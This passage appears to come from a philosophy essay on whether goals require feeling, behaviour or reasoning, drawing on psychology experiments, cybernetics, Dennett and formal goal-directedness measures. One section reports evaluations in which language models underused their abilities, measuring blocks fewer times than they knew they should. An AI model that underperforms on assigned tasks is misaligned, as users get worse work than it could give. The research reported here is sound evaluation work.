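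Doyle and Gray also found no sign that people thought the son had acted worse because they saw more of a mind in the dead father. Participants who believed more strongly in God saw more mind in the father but didn't judge the son's decision about the menu more harshly. This fits the debate about posthumous harm, where one can object to overriding a dead man's wish without thinking that he still has it. The evidence is a bit unclear, because the scale combined statements like "it was immoral" with the statement that the decision caused the father suffering. Someone who thinks that death is the end could agree that the decision was immoral without agreeing that the father suffered.

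### Chases without a chaser

People attribute goals even to geometric shapes. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of shapes moving around. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) reviews the research that followed. Viewers of such films usually say that the triangles were fighting, not that one triangle vibrated near another. A three-year-old girl who watched a similar film said the daddy was chasing the little one, and that "he didn't catch him, so he got mad and broke the house".

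Very simple displays can produce this impression. A short line moving across a blank screen looks more alive if it turns to face its new direction when it changes course. In other displays, arrows that keep pointing at a target look like wolves hunting a sheep, even though they are moving at random.

People can see the arrows as chasing something without believing that the arrows want to catch it. The impression is more like an optical illusion, which can persist after we know how it works. A thing looks as if it has a goal when it moves by itself, faces something and follows it. But we can't learn from this what having a goal requires, just as we can't learn from counterfeit money what makes a banknote genuine. Viewers who describe the film's plot may also be saying what the triangle wants in the story, as readers do with Orme.

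Infants are more interesting, because they presumably aren't following the conventions of storytelling. In one experiment that Torabian and Grossman describe, 3-month-olds watched a box repeatedly move by itself towards a cone. They showed more interest if the box then approached a new object, which suggests they had taken the cone to be its goal. Experiments that Amanda Woodward published in 1998 suggest that infants also attribute goals to human hands by five months.

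György Gergely and Gergely Csibra showed infants a shape that went around a barrier to reach another shape. They then removed the barrier, and the shape either went straight to the other one or made the same detour, which was now pointless. If infants had only learned how the shape moves, they should expect the detour. If they understood the detour as a way to reach the other shape, they should expect the direct route. Gergely and Csibra interpret their results as support for the second explanation.

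On their account, an infant needs to represent only an action, an outcome and the physical obstacles in between, and to assume that the action is an efficient way to reach the outcome given those obstacles. This stance, which they call the *teleological stance*, doesn't involve attributing beliefs or feelings to the shape. Older children can also take a *mentalistic stance*, in which desires set the goals, and the child judges whether an action is efficient by the obstacles the agent believes are there instead of the actual ones.

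Suppose Ada walks to the station the long way round because the bridge is closed. Someone who takes the teleological stance can explain her route by the location of the station and the closed bridge. Now suppose the bridge is open but Ada thinks it's closed. Given the actual obstacles, her detour is no longer an efficient way to reach the station, so the observer will either be puzzled or conclude that she is going somewhere else. To see that the station is still her goal, the observer has to take her mistake into account.

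If Gergely and Csibra are right, people can attribute goals before they can attribute beliefs. Rebecca Saxe and colleagues think the early stage is not so simple, and that even infants who only connect an agent with an object are attributing something mental. There is also evidence that infants under one keep track of what others know. In one puppet show, a lion preferred one of two toys, and elephants then opened doors that let it reach one or the other. Ten-month-olds preferred the elephant that let the lion reach the toy it liked, but only if the elephants had seen which toy that was. If infants think about what others know at ten months, there is less time for an earlier stage at which they think only about goals.

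Even if there is such a stage, adults might not have the same concept. A small child may call any friendly man who visits the house "uncle", and we wouldn't conclude that being an uncle has nothing to do with having siblings. Infants' behavior is decent evidence that people can think about goals without thinking about beliefs, but weaker evidence that adults would still say that something had a goal if they were convinced it had no beliefs.

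### "Acme wants to change its corporate image"

Companies are a better test of the adult concept because adults talk seriously about companies' goals. In *Intuitions about consciousness*, Knobe and Prinz (2008) gave people sentences about an invented company, Acme Corporation, and asked how natural they sounded, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Average ratings were between 5.2 and 6.6 for sentences about what the company believes, wants, knows, intends or has decided, and between 2.1 and 4.7 for sentences about its experiences, such as feeling excruciating pain.

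Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, repeated this with 51 people taking classes at the University of Pittsburgh. "Acme Corporation wants to change its corporate image" got 6.1, "is now experiencing great joy" got 2.9 and "is feeling excruciating pain" got 1.6. "Is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising" got 4.0. An urge to advertise is a kind of desire, but people seem to have been reluctant to say that a corporation experiences one.

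Knobe and Prinz tried to isolate the effect of the word "feeling". "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored only 2.8. They concluded that people will say a company regrets something as long as this doesn't mean that it feels anything. But the second sentence also leaves out what the regret is about, so "Acme Corp. is feeling regret about its recent decision" might have scored higher.

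Sytsma and Machery doubt that the results have much to do with experience. They gave 22 other people sentences about what Acme does. "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" got 6.2, and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" got 1.2. People know that companies can't smile, cry or wince, so they might reject "is feeling excruciating pain" for the same reason they reject the burrito sentence. Knobe and Prinz reply that a company could be in a state that works like depression. If cash ran low, for instance, its departments might stop their projects and reflect on their mistakes. Sytsma and Machery answer that people who read a single sentence about Acme are unlikely to imagine such a state.

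This dispute is about why people reject the sentences about feelings. Both sides agree that people find "Acme wants to change its corporate image" natural. If people mean that the company itself wants something, and also think it feels nothing, then at least their everyday use of "wants" doesn't require feeling.

Mark Phelan, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols (2013) reject the first part of this. They argue that people understand such sentences as being about the company's members. "The jury is hungry" is true because the jurors are hungry, and nobody who says it thinks the jury feels a separate hunger of its own. If "Acme wants to change its image" just means that its managers want this, then it attributes the desire to people who can feel joy and pain, and it is no evidence of whether people think something can want without feeling.

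A sentence about what a company wants can't always be about what its managers want. Suppose each of Acme's managers privately likes the old image but votes for a new one because she thinks the others want it. Acme then hires designers and tells the newspapers about its plans. It still seems true that Acme wants to change its image, although none of its managers does. One could say that the sentence is now about what the managers are jointly committed to, but that is different from what each of them wants. The people in these experiments probably weren't thinking of such an unusual company, and most of them may well have had the managers in mind, as Phelan, Arico and Nichols say.

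Another limitation is that people rated how natural the sentences sounded. "The market is nervous today" also sounds natural, at least to readers of financial news. High ratings show that we habitually talk as if companies have goals, but we would need to ask further questions to find out whether people think a company literally has one.

### Robots and an enchanted chair

Sytsma and Machery think experimenters should compare things that behave and function in the same way, so that if people still attribute different states to them, the difference can't be due to behavior. They mention one of Knobe and Prinz's own cases, in which a sorceress gives a chair a mind. The chair thinks, plans, makes requests, and complains when people don't carry them out properly. Asked whether it can feel happy or sad, people gave an average of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. So being made of wood doesn't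 seem to matter much, as long as the thing is a single individual that complains in the right way.

Bryce Huebner came closer to what Sytsma and Machery ask for by describing a robot that acts exactly like a human being. According to Mind Hacks' *Intuitions about phenomenal consciousness* (2008), people would say that the robot believes triangles have three sides, but not that it feels happy when it gets what it wants. The robot's behavior can't explain this difference, since it matches a person's. The rejected sentence also presupposes that the robot wants things. People may have accepted that part and objected only to the feeling, but we can't tell, because they were responding to the whole sentence.

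Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, asked children about wanting more directly. They showed 189 Italian children, aged about five, seven and nine, a picture of a person and a picture of one of two robots, and asked 25 yes-or-no questions about each picture. Five of the questions were about desires and intentions, and five were about emotions. The children's scores for the person were almost the same on both sets, but for the robots they said yes to about one more question out of five on desires and intentions than on emotions. They also attributed more desires and intentions than perceptions to the robots, but did the reverse for the person.

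So these children found it easier to believe that a robot wants things than that it has emotions, though they attributed some emotions to the robots too. The five-year-olds attributed more of a mind to the robots overall than the older children did, whichever robot they saw. The seven- and nine-year-olds attributed more of a mind to the robot that looked more human. A robot's face isn't evidence of its goals, so the older children were at least partly responding to appearances. The children were also judging from a picture, without seeing the robot do anything.

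Doyle and Gray asked 225 people how much of a mind a robot had after workers dismantled it for spare parts. In the story, the robot, Sonny, was either a simple work device or a sophisticated machine with emotions, intentions and hopes for the future. The sophisticated Sonny scored 3.40 out of 7 if it was switched on when the workers took it apart, and 2.46 if it was switched off. The simple Sonny scored about 2 either way.

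Few, if any, of these participants can have been relying on the idea that Sonny went to heaven, because their belief in God didn't predict their ratings. But it is hard to see what a pile of spare parts could be planning, and the questions again included the phrase "in some way". The result is probably best explained by a habit of continuing to think of something as having a mind once one has started.

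### What people say "intentionally" means

So far people have attributed goals and wants quite freely, often to things that they don't think can feel. They seem stricter when asked to explain what they mean. In 1997, Malle and Knobe asked people what it means to do something intentionally. People mentioned wanting an outcome, believing that the action would lead to it, intending to perform the action, and being aware of what one is doing. In a further experiment, Malle and Knobe found that people also look for skill. If Ada, who has never held a dart before, wants and tries to hit the bullseye and does so on her first throw, most of us would hesitate to say that she hit it intentionally.

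Roughly, a desire for an outcome and a belief about how to get it lead to an intention, and the intention leads to an intentional action if the person has the skill to carry it out and knows what she is doing.

This seems to conflict with the other experiments. A box on a screen has no beliefs and isn't aware of anything, yet babies treat it as having a goal. Acme may not be aware of anything either. One could conclude that people's considered view is the stricter one, and that all the goals they attribute so easily are loose talk or illusion.

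But Malle and Knobe were asking about *acting* intentionally, which takes more than having a goal. Ada's dart shows that skill is one of the extra requirements, since the bullseye was clearly her goal whether or not she hit it intentionally. Awareness seems to be another. Suppose a man hums louder whenever his neighbor turns up the radio, but doesn't notice that he does. We wouldn't say he is humming intentionally, but we might say he is trying to drown out the radio. People also list desire and belief as separate parts of acting intentionally, so they don't seem to think that a desire already includes a belief about how to satisfy it.

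Belief is harder to set aside than skill or awareness because, as in the case of Ada and the bridge, we often can't work out what someone is trying to do without knowing what she thinks will work. People may mention belief when they explain intentional action because they are thinking of human beings, who are often wrong about things. Cases like Ada's give us a good reason to attribute beliefs to anything that acts on mistakes, but they don't show what people would say about something that has no beliefs and so can't act on a mistaken one, such as the box moving towards the cone.

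We also shouldn't assume that people's definitions are more reliable than their ordinary use of a word. Someone might define a chair as a thing with four legs but still call a five-legged office chair a chair. The best evidence would probably come from asking the same people both kinds of question about the same thing. An experimenter could describe a machine that reliably gets to the cone whatever is in its way, say that it has no beliefs or feelings, and ask whether the cone is literally its goal or whether it only moves as if it were.

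## Is behaving as if one had a goal enough to have one?

A machine that reaches a cone whatever stands in its way behaves as if the cone were its goal. Some people think that behaving this way is enough to have a goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave this view its best-known form, proposing that purposeful behavior is behavior that corrects itself and that both machines and animals can behave this way.

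The idea came from war work. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device wasn't a success, but working on it led Wiener to think about systems that reduce the gap between how things are and how someone intends them to be.

### A thermostat and a homing missile

The mechanism is *negative feedback*, in which a system measures its error, or how far it is from some state, and uses that measurement to reduce the error. Suppose Ada sets the thermostat in her flat to 20°C. If the room is at temperature $T$, the error is $e = 20 - T$. The thermostat turns the heating on when $e$ rises above 0.5 and off when $e$ falls below −0.5. If she opens a window and the room cools to 19.4°C, the heating comes on and stays on until the room passes 20.5°C. The thermostat has no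 information about windows, and would do the same if the room cooled because a door blew open or the weather changed.

A heat-seeking missile works in a similar way, except that its target moves. A sensor measures the angle between the missile's direction of flight and the direction of the aircraft's engine, and the fins turn the missile towards the engine, faster when the angle is larger. When the pilot swerves left, the angle grows and the missile turns left too. As the angle shrinks, the missile straightens out. A shell can't do this, because nothing corrects its course once it has left the gun. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore thought that a gun only serves the purposes of whoever fires it, while a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship has a purpose of its own.

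This account explains how a future event can seem to guide what happens now. The missile's present error steers it, and the collision is a result of that steering, not its cause.

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked nearly every part of this in 1950, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener asked us to imagine a car following a man down a road to run him over. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether the car is controlled by a human being or by sensors and controls. Taylor's answer is that the human driver wants to hit the man. On his account, something behaves purposefully only if it desires some future state and believes that what it is doing will help bring that state about, though it needn't feel the desire.

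The driver and the automatic car would probably differ in other ways too. If the man ran into a shop, the driver might park and wait for him, while the car might drive into the window. But an engineer could make the car wait too, and then make it do whatever else the driver would do. The disagreement is about whether anything would still be missing after that.

### Looking for something that doesn't exist

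Suppose a chemist spends thirty years looking for a drug to cure a disease, but no such drug is possible. Finding a cure is still her goal. But Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purposeful behavior needs "signals from the goal", and a cure that doesn't exist can't send any. Taylor and later Israel Scheffler both raised this objection, which philosophers call the problem of the missing goal-object. Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) gives the example of a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched, which has dried up.

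The way the thermostat works suggests a solution. If Ada leaves every window open in January, her flat may never reach 20°C, so there is no warm room to send signals. The thermostat still works, because it compares the room's current temperature with the setting on its dial. Similarly, the chemist compares each drug's results with her idea of what a cure would do, and both the results and the idea exist even though the cure doesn't.

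This is a good repair, but it requires giving up the claim that purpose is purely a matter of behavior. A cure is now the chemist's goal partly because of something inside her. If we only watched her test one compound after another, we couldn't tell whether she was after a cure, a Nobel Prize or a salary.

Behavior can fail to show what the goal is even when the target exists. A missile on course for an aircraft's engine is also on course for the aircraft. If the pilot drops a burning flare and the missile follows it, we learn that the missile was homing on heat, but not whether it was tracking the hottest thing in view or the nearest hot thing. More experiments would narrow this down. Larry Wright used a similar case to separate goals from functions. Tiny plankton move up and down in the water over the day, and experiments with lamps can show that they are keeping the light around them roughly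 constant. They benefit from something else that varies with the light. Wright thought it was a steady oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be something like avoiding predators.

Ernest Nagel (not the Thomas Nagel who described the betrayed man) tried to improve the feedback account without appealing to anything like a desire inside the system. To have a goal, he required, a system must be able to reach the same end by different routes and from different starting points, and must compensate when something pushes it off course. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the rim seems to meet these conditions, so he needed another to exclude it. Okasha thinks no version of this approach has managed to exclude the marble while also picking out a single goal for each process and allowing for missing goal-objects. He prefers to appeal directly to an inner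 state that represents the goal and helps produce the behavior, though he doesn't require the representation to be conscious.

### Goals as borrowed desires

According to Okasha, Andrew Woodfield thought that our core concept of pursuing a goal involves wanting to achieve it, which would explain why the chemist seems such an easy case. He thought we also have a broader concept, which covers any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. On this view, the chemist can pursue a cure that doesn't exist because people can want things that don't exist. We can also say that the thermostat is trying to keep the flat at 20°C because its dial setting does some of what a desire does in us.

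Nagel objected that this can't explain all the cases that biologists care about. A tadpole reliably develops into a frog, but it's hard to find anything in its genes that resembles a desire to be a frog. Okasha agrees with Nagel about the tadpole. Woodfield could answer that a developing tadpole isn't pursuing a goal. That answer seems easier to accept if we are asking about the ordinary concept of a goal, since few people would say that the tadpole is *trying* to become a frog.

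If Woodfield is right, behavior matters only as evidence of an inner state. But his view leaves open how closely that state must resemble wanting, and whether wanting requires reasoning or experience.

Okasha finds three different uses of goal talk in biology. Philosophers and biologists in the last century applied it to processes as varied as wound healing and bird migration, and assumed that these processes had something important in common. Okasha doubts that they do, since we learn nothing about how a salmon finds its stream by knowing how a salamander regrows a leg. The processes may belong together only because they all remind us of a person pursuing a goal. He thinks an inner representation of the goal is the best candidate for a real common feature, but he isn't sure that tadpoles and wounds have such representations.

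Researchers on animal behavior mean something more specific when they say an animal has a goal. When a predator approaches its nest, a piping plover acts as if it had a broken wing and moves away, adjusting the display to where the predator goes. Carolyn Ristau argues that the plover wants to lead the predator away from its young, and she means this as a literal account of what causes the display. Okasha thinks claims of this kind are probably true of some animals.

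Evolutionary biologists also say that worker honeybees eat the eggs of other workers because they want the queen's offspring to survive. They needn't mean this literally. Okasha says that the bee doesn't want anything and is just responding to its hormones, but he thinks such talk is still useful, because natural selection has usually shaped an animal's traits to serve a single overall end. Such talk is misleading when the traits don't serve a single end. A parasite can make an ant climb a blade of grass every evening and cling to the top, where a sheep is likely to eat it, and a biologist who tried to explain this as part of the ant's plans would get confused.

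Okasha allows that a bee can behave as if it had a goal without having one. Daniel Dennett thinks this distinction is less significant than it seems.

### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we predict its behavior from the laws of physics and the state of its parts. From the *design stance*, we assume it will do what it is designed to do, as when we predict, without looking inside an alarm clock, that it will ring at the time we set. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

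Suppose Ada hears that a television crew will be outside the courthouse at noon. Anyone who knows that she wants fame can predict that she'll be there. Nobody could predict this from her neurons, and predicting it from her atoms would take far too long. Similarly, a chess player facing a computer can expect it to protect its queen without knowing its program.

The intentional stance is easy to apply even when the object of a goal doesn't exist. If we attribute to the chemist a desire for a cure and a belief that one exists, we can predict that she'll order more compounds. The cure is impossible, but that doesn't affect the prediction.

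*Interpretationism* is a stronger view than this advice about prediction. It holds that to have beliefs and goals just is to be something whose behavior we can predict and explain well by attributing them. On this view, no further fact inside Ada makes it true that she wants fame.

The view is somewhat stricter than it sounds. We can predict that a stone will fall by saying that it wants to reach the ground, but this gains us nothing, since we can predict the fall from gravity and also work out the stone's speed. Attributing a goal to Ada lets us predict things that we otherwise couldn't. Thermostats are a borderline case, and Dennett is happy to include them.

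An interpretationist doesn't have to say that an animal is planning whenever it appears to be. When something blocks its way, a hunting *Portia* spider seems to study the ground and then takes a detour, even if this means losing sight of its prey. This looks like planning, but Okasha describes experiments in which the spider turned out to be following a simple rule based on whether there were horizontal lines in front of it. If an experimenter arranged the lines so that the rule led the wrong way, a planner would sometimes notice and the spider wouldn't, so we predict its behavior better by attributing the rule. The spider might still be trying to reach its prey, because one can have a goal and be bad at working out how to achieve it.

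An opponent can ask whether a creature that passes every such test could still lack goals. Okasha says that if there is a difference between really having goals and behaving in every respect as if one did, no experiment could detect it, because an experimenter would observe the same things in both cases. Interpretationists take this as a reason to think there is no difference. But it is a reason only if behavior is our only evidence, and we can sometimes look at how the behavior comes about.

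### Every reply written in advance

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine meant to show why this matters. In his example, a huge team of programmers writes down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. When you type a remark, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line. Each time you reply, it searches for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far, until the hour is up. Its replies are as sensible as those of the people who wrote them, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster.

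Block was writing about intelligence, but we can adapt his example to goals. Suppose the programmers keep only the conversations in which the machine's side sounds like someone who wants to be famous. It asks whether you know any journalists and sounds offended if you praise another detective. For an hour, you can predict it very well by assuming that it wants fame, even though all it ever does is look up a line and type it.

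An interpretationist can rightly say that such a machine is impossible. If you choose from just 100 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the list needs about $100^{30} = 10^{60}$ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Any real machine that could talk like this would have to work out its replies in some cleverer way, so a long and sensible conversation is good evidence of something more than a list. But interpretationism is a view about what it is to have a goal, so it ought to give the right answer about imaginary machines too.

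She can also point out that an hour of typing is a small part of what a person can do. Ada would still want fame in the second hour, when the machine has run out of lines. But Block could reply by imagining a longer list that gives a robot's movements for every situation that could arise in eighty years.

Or she can accept that the machine wants fame. If surgeons opened Ada's skull and found something bizarre, we wouldn't conclude that she had never wanted anything, and it isn't clear why the machine's insides should matter more than Ada's.

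This last reply is better than it first seems, but Ada differs from the machine. If she stopped wanting fame, she would stop phoning journalists and lose interest in the courthouse, because one state explains all of this behavior. Deleting a line from the machine changes only one reply in one conversation. The lines all fit a desire for fame because the programmers chose them that way, just as Orme's novelist chose his. So even if we had recorded everything the machine would ever do, we'd still have to ask where its behavior came from before deciding whether the goal was the machine's.

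### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea by measuring how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it is pursuing a certain goal than if we assume that it chooses at random.

Suppose a mouse has to choose between a left arm and a right arm, and there is cheese in one of them. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can tell which. To find out how strongly its choices are directed at the cheese, we go through four steps:

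1. We give each outcome a value, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. We imagine a range of mice that pursue the cheese more or less reliably. Each goes to the cheese with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$. If $\beta$ is 0 the mouse chooses at random, and the higher $\beta$ is, the more reliably it gets the cheese.
3. We pick the value of $\beta$ that best predicts what the real mouse does.
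4. We take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the real mouse's choices, and subtract the same figure for a coin toss.

For a single choice between two options, this is

$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S)\big] - \log\tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $S$ is the side the cheese is on, $D$ is the mouse's choice, and $\pi_\beta$ is the probability that the model gives to that choice. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", because apart from how often they get the cheese, the imagined mice are as random as possible. If the real mouse finds the cheese with probability $p$, the best model does so too, and the formula becomes

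$$\log 2 + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

MacDermott and colleagues give the scores for a mouse that is right 80% or 100% of the time. The other scores below come from the same formula, using natural logarithms.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best $\beta$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | log 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |

The scores measure evidence. If the 90% mouse gets nine out of ten choices right, the best model makes that exact run of choices about 40 times as probable as a coin toss does, and 40 is roughly $e^{10 \times 0.37}$.

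A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since it is just as unlikely to be choosing at random. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The scores also depend on how easy the goal is. In a test on a small grid, a simulated agent scored lower when more squares counted as the goal, because it would have reached one of them fairly often anyway.

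The method has acknowledged limits. Anything whose behavior is completely predictable gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so we have to choose a goal that isn't just a description of the behavior. To work out a score, we also have to be able to try out different behavior in the same surroundings and see what results, rather than just watch. A low score may only mean that we guessed the wrong goal.

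### No cheese, and the wrong kind

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a case with no cheese. The mouse searches both arms, but nothing it does can get it any cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect, so the searching mouse scores the same as a sleeping one. Similarly, nothing the chemist does affects whether a cure is found, so she scores no higher for curing the disease than a neighbor who spends those thirty years doing no research.

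Rajcic and Søgaard object that this makes the measure too permissive, because zero is also the highest score any behavior could get here, so every behavior counts as equally directed at the cheese. "Too permissive" seems the wrong description, since a score of zero never supports attributing a goal. But they are right that the score can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't, which is again the problem of the missing goal-object.

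They also ask which goal the mouse has. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We could test this by putting out different foods, but there would always be a more detailed description of the goal that fitted everything we had seen. Similarly, when several squares in the grid test counted as the goal, the agent always went to the nearest ones, so its choices fitted the narrower goal of reaching just those squares even better than the real goal.

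Their third complaint is that the result depends on the model we start with. If both arms lead to the same black hole, one person may say that the mouse can't affect the outcome, while another may count the two routes as different outcomes of equal value. If we add a second mouse, and each mouse's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, we can't treat either as a lone agent in surroundings that don't respond to it. There are models for such cases, but the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible choices grows.

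Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The first claim may be right, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about whether the mouse is after the cheese. A coastline's length depends on how finely we measure it, and it may have no true length, but the coast still exists. Similarly, it can be true that the mouse went left to get something to eat even if there is no exact answer to how goal-directed it is or whether its goal includes cream cheese.

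They also don't think that looking inside will settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train another program to identify a network's task from its internal settings. That program did no better than guessing. But different settings can do the same job, so this is a bit like comparing every cell in two people's brains to work out what they want. They also point out that the way an animal represents its goal may not match the goal itself. A mouse that has learned to look for cheese might represent it only as something yellow.

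### Unwilling or unable?

A low score can reflect a lack of ability. A mouse with a blocked nose might go to the cheese only 60% of the time and score 0.02, although it is trying as hard as the mouse that never misses.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two in language models, the programs behind chatbots. They define goal-directedness as how far a system uses the abilities it has towards a goal that someone has given it:

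$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

Here $R$ is how well the system does on average, $R_0$ is how well it would do by acting at random, and $R_c$ is how well it would do if it made full use of its abilities. A system that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it doesn't perform very well.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but every measurement contains some random error. With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower averaging 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. The score is the height a model gains over random choice, divided by the most it could gain given how well it can measure. A model that can measure perfectly but builds towers averaging 16.5 cm therefore scores $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. A model that measures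 less accurately, and could average at most 16.5 cm, scores 1 if it reaches that average.

To estimate $R_c$, Everitt and colleagues asked each model to do the parts of the task separately. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build something than when it only had to find the height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level it could have reached. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones, but the method doesn't depend on the model.

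It depends on the assumption that a model tries at least as hard on a part of the task as on the whole, and it covers only the goal in the instructions. A model that skimps on measuring may lack motivation, or its training may have given it something like a competing goal of finishing quickly. Similarly, if Ada spends a free evening watching television when she could have phoned editors, she may want fame only weakly, or she may want it a lot but be tired.

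Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also allow for a system's mistakes about its surroundings. They had a language model move towards a target through grids with walls, one step at a time. They also trained a second program to read, from the model's internal activity, where the model represented itself, the walls and the target. These maps were rough. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. Many of the model's wrong moves were therefore sensible steps towards the target, given where its internal activity seemed to place the target.

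Some of the matches must be coincidences, since on many squares more than one of the four moves is good. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once, so they haven't shown that the model uses anything like the map they read off to choose its moves. But this is the right kind of evidence for the searching mouse. If we found that it thought there was cheese on the left, we could tell that it was looking for cheese even though there wasn't any. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* similarly proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that store information about a goal from those that only seem to have one.

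### Trying the test on Orme and Zed

Orme is fictional, so he doesn't behave at all. Yet a reader can take the intentional stance towards him and correctly predict what happens in chapter four, so an interpretationist who accepts any successful prediction as enough would have to say that Orme has goals. The interpretationist can avoid this by requiring the thing with the goal to be the thing whose behavior we predict, which here is the novelist.

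The formal measures have the same problem. To score Orme, we'd need a choice he makes, and we'd have to be able to vary what he does and see how it affects his chances of fame. If we counted the words on the page as the choice, we'd be scoring the novelist, who chose them.

Zed behaved as if he wanted a cremation when he wrote the letter in March, and if the nearest crematorium had closed in April, he would presumably have named another. By Friday he is dead and does nothing. An undertaker who knows about the letter might use it to guess what the family will ask for, but that is a prediction about the family's behavior, not Zed's, and it is wrong in the version where they bury him.

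Ada still wants fame while she is in dreamless sleep and doing nothing, so a behavioral test for having a goal has to cover what something would do in other circumstances. If someone woke her because a reporter was at the door, she would get up and look for her good coat. Zed is dead and can't be woken, and Orme is fictional and never existed, so neither of them has a goal now, even if having one only requires being disposed to behave in the right way.

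## Does having a goal require reasoning?

Ada's thermostat behaves as if it were trying to warm her flat, but it doesn't reason about how to do so. That may be why it has no goal of its own, if only things that reason can have goals. How plausible this requirement is depends on how much reasoning is needed.

The weakest version of the claim is that anything with a goal must *represent* the outcome, meaning that something in it stands for the state of affairs it is set to bring about. A stronger version requires means-end reasoning, so anything with a goal must do things because it thinks they will lead to that outcome. The strongest version also requires the ability to ask whether the outcome is worth pursuing, and to drop the goal if it isn't.

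The thermostat may pass the least demanding version, since its dial arguably represents a temperature that the room hasn't reached yet. But it doesn't reason about means and ends. If an electrician wired it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would turn the air conditioner on when the room got cold and leave it on as the room got colder.

A two-year-old who pushes a chair to the kitchen counter to get biscuits does better, because he has the biscuits in mind and thinks the chair will help him reach them. If his father puts the biscuits on the floor, he forgets about the chair. But he doesn't wonder whether he ought to care so much about biscuits. Ada can also question what she wants. She might read the memoirs of a miserable film star and decide that fame isn't worth having.

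| | Represents the outcome | Acts because it takes the act to lead there | Can assess and revise the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Arguably, with its dial | No | No |
| Digger wasp | Probably | Unclear | No sign of it |
| Rat | Yes | Yes, after some kinds of training | No sign of it |
| Small child | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Ends that nobody chose

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* describes a creature, the *wanton*, that never assesses its goals. A wanton acts on its desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. The other is a wanton, who takes the drug whenever the craving is his strongest desire and has no view about whether it should be. Frankfurt thought that very young children and all non-human animals with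 desires are wantons too.

Frankfurt denied that wantons are persons, but not that they have goals. He said that a wanton might reason very well about how to get what it wants. A wanton addict might spend a week finding out which pharmacy has the weakest lock. It would be odd to say that he isn't trying to get the drug just because he never asks whether he should.

Christine Korsgaard says something similar about animals. In her view, instinct presents the world to an animal as full of things to seek and avoid, so a hungry fox sees a hen as something to eat. The fox may be clever about getting into the henhouse, but it can't notice that hunger is drawing it towards the hen and ask whether that is a good reason to go. Human beings can ask this, so they have to decide whether to act on their inclinations. Korsgaard still thinks the fox acts for an end, although it didn't choose the end.

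The hen still seems to be the fox's goal, rather than nature's, even if nature gave the fox that goal. Where a goal came from doesn't seem to determine whose it is. If Ada's mother was a failed actress who brought her up to want fame, fame is still Ada's goal.

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) seems at first to set a stricter requirement. She thought an action is intentional if a certain kind of "why?" question applies to it. If we ask Ada why she is phoning, she can say she wants her name in the papers. Anscombe also imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. We would ask what he wants it for, and if he said he just wanted it and there was nothing good about having it, we wouldn't understand him. So when humans want something, they seem to be able to say what is desirable about it.

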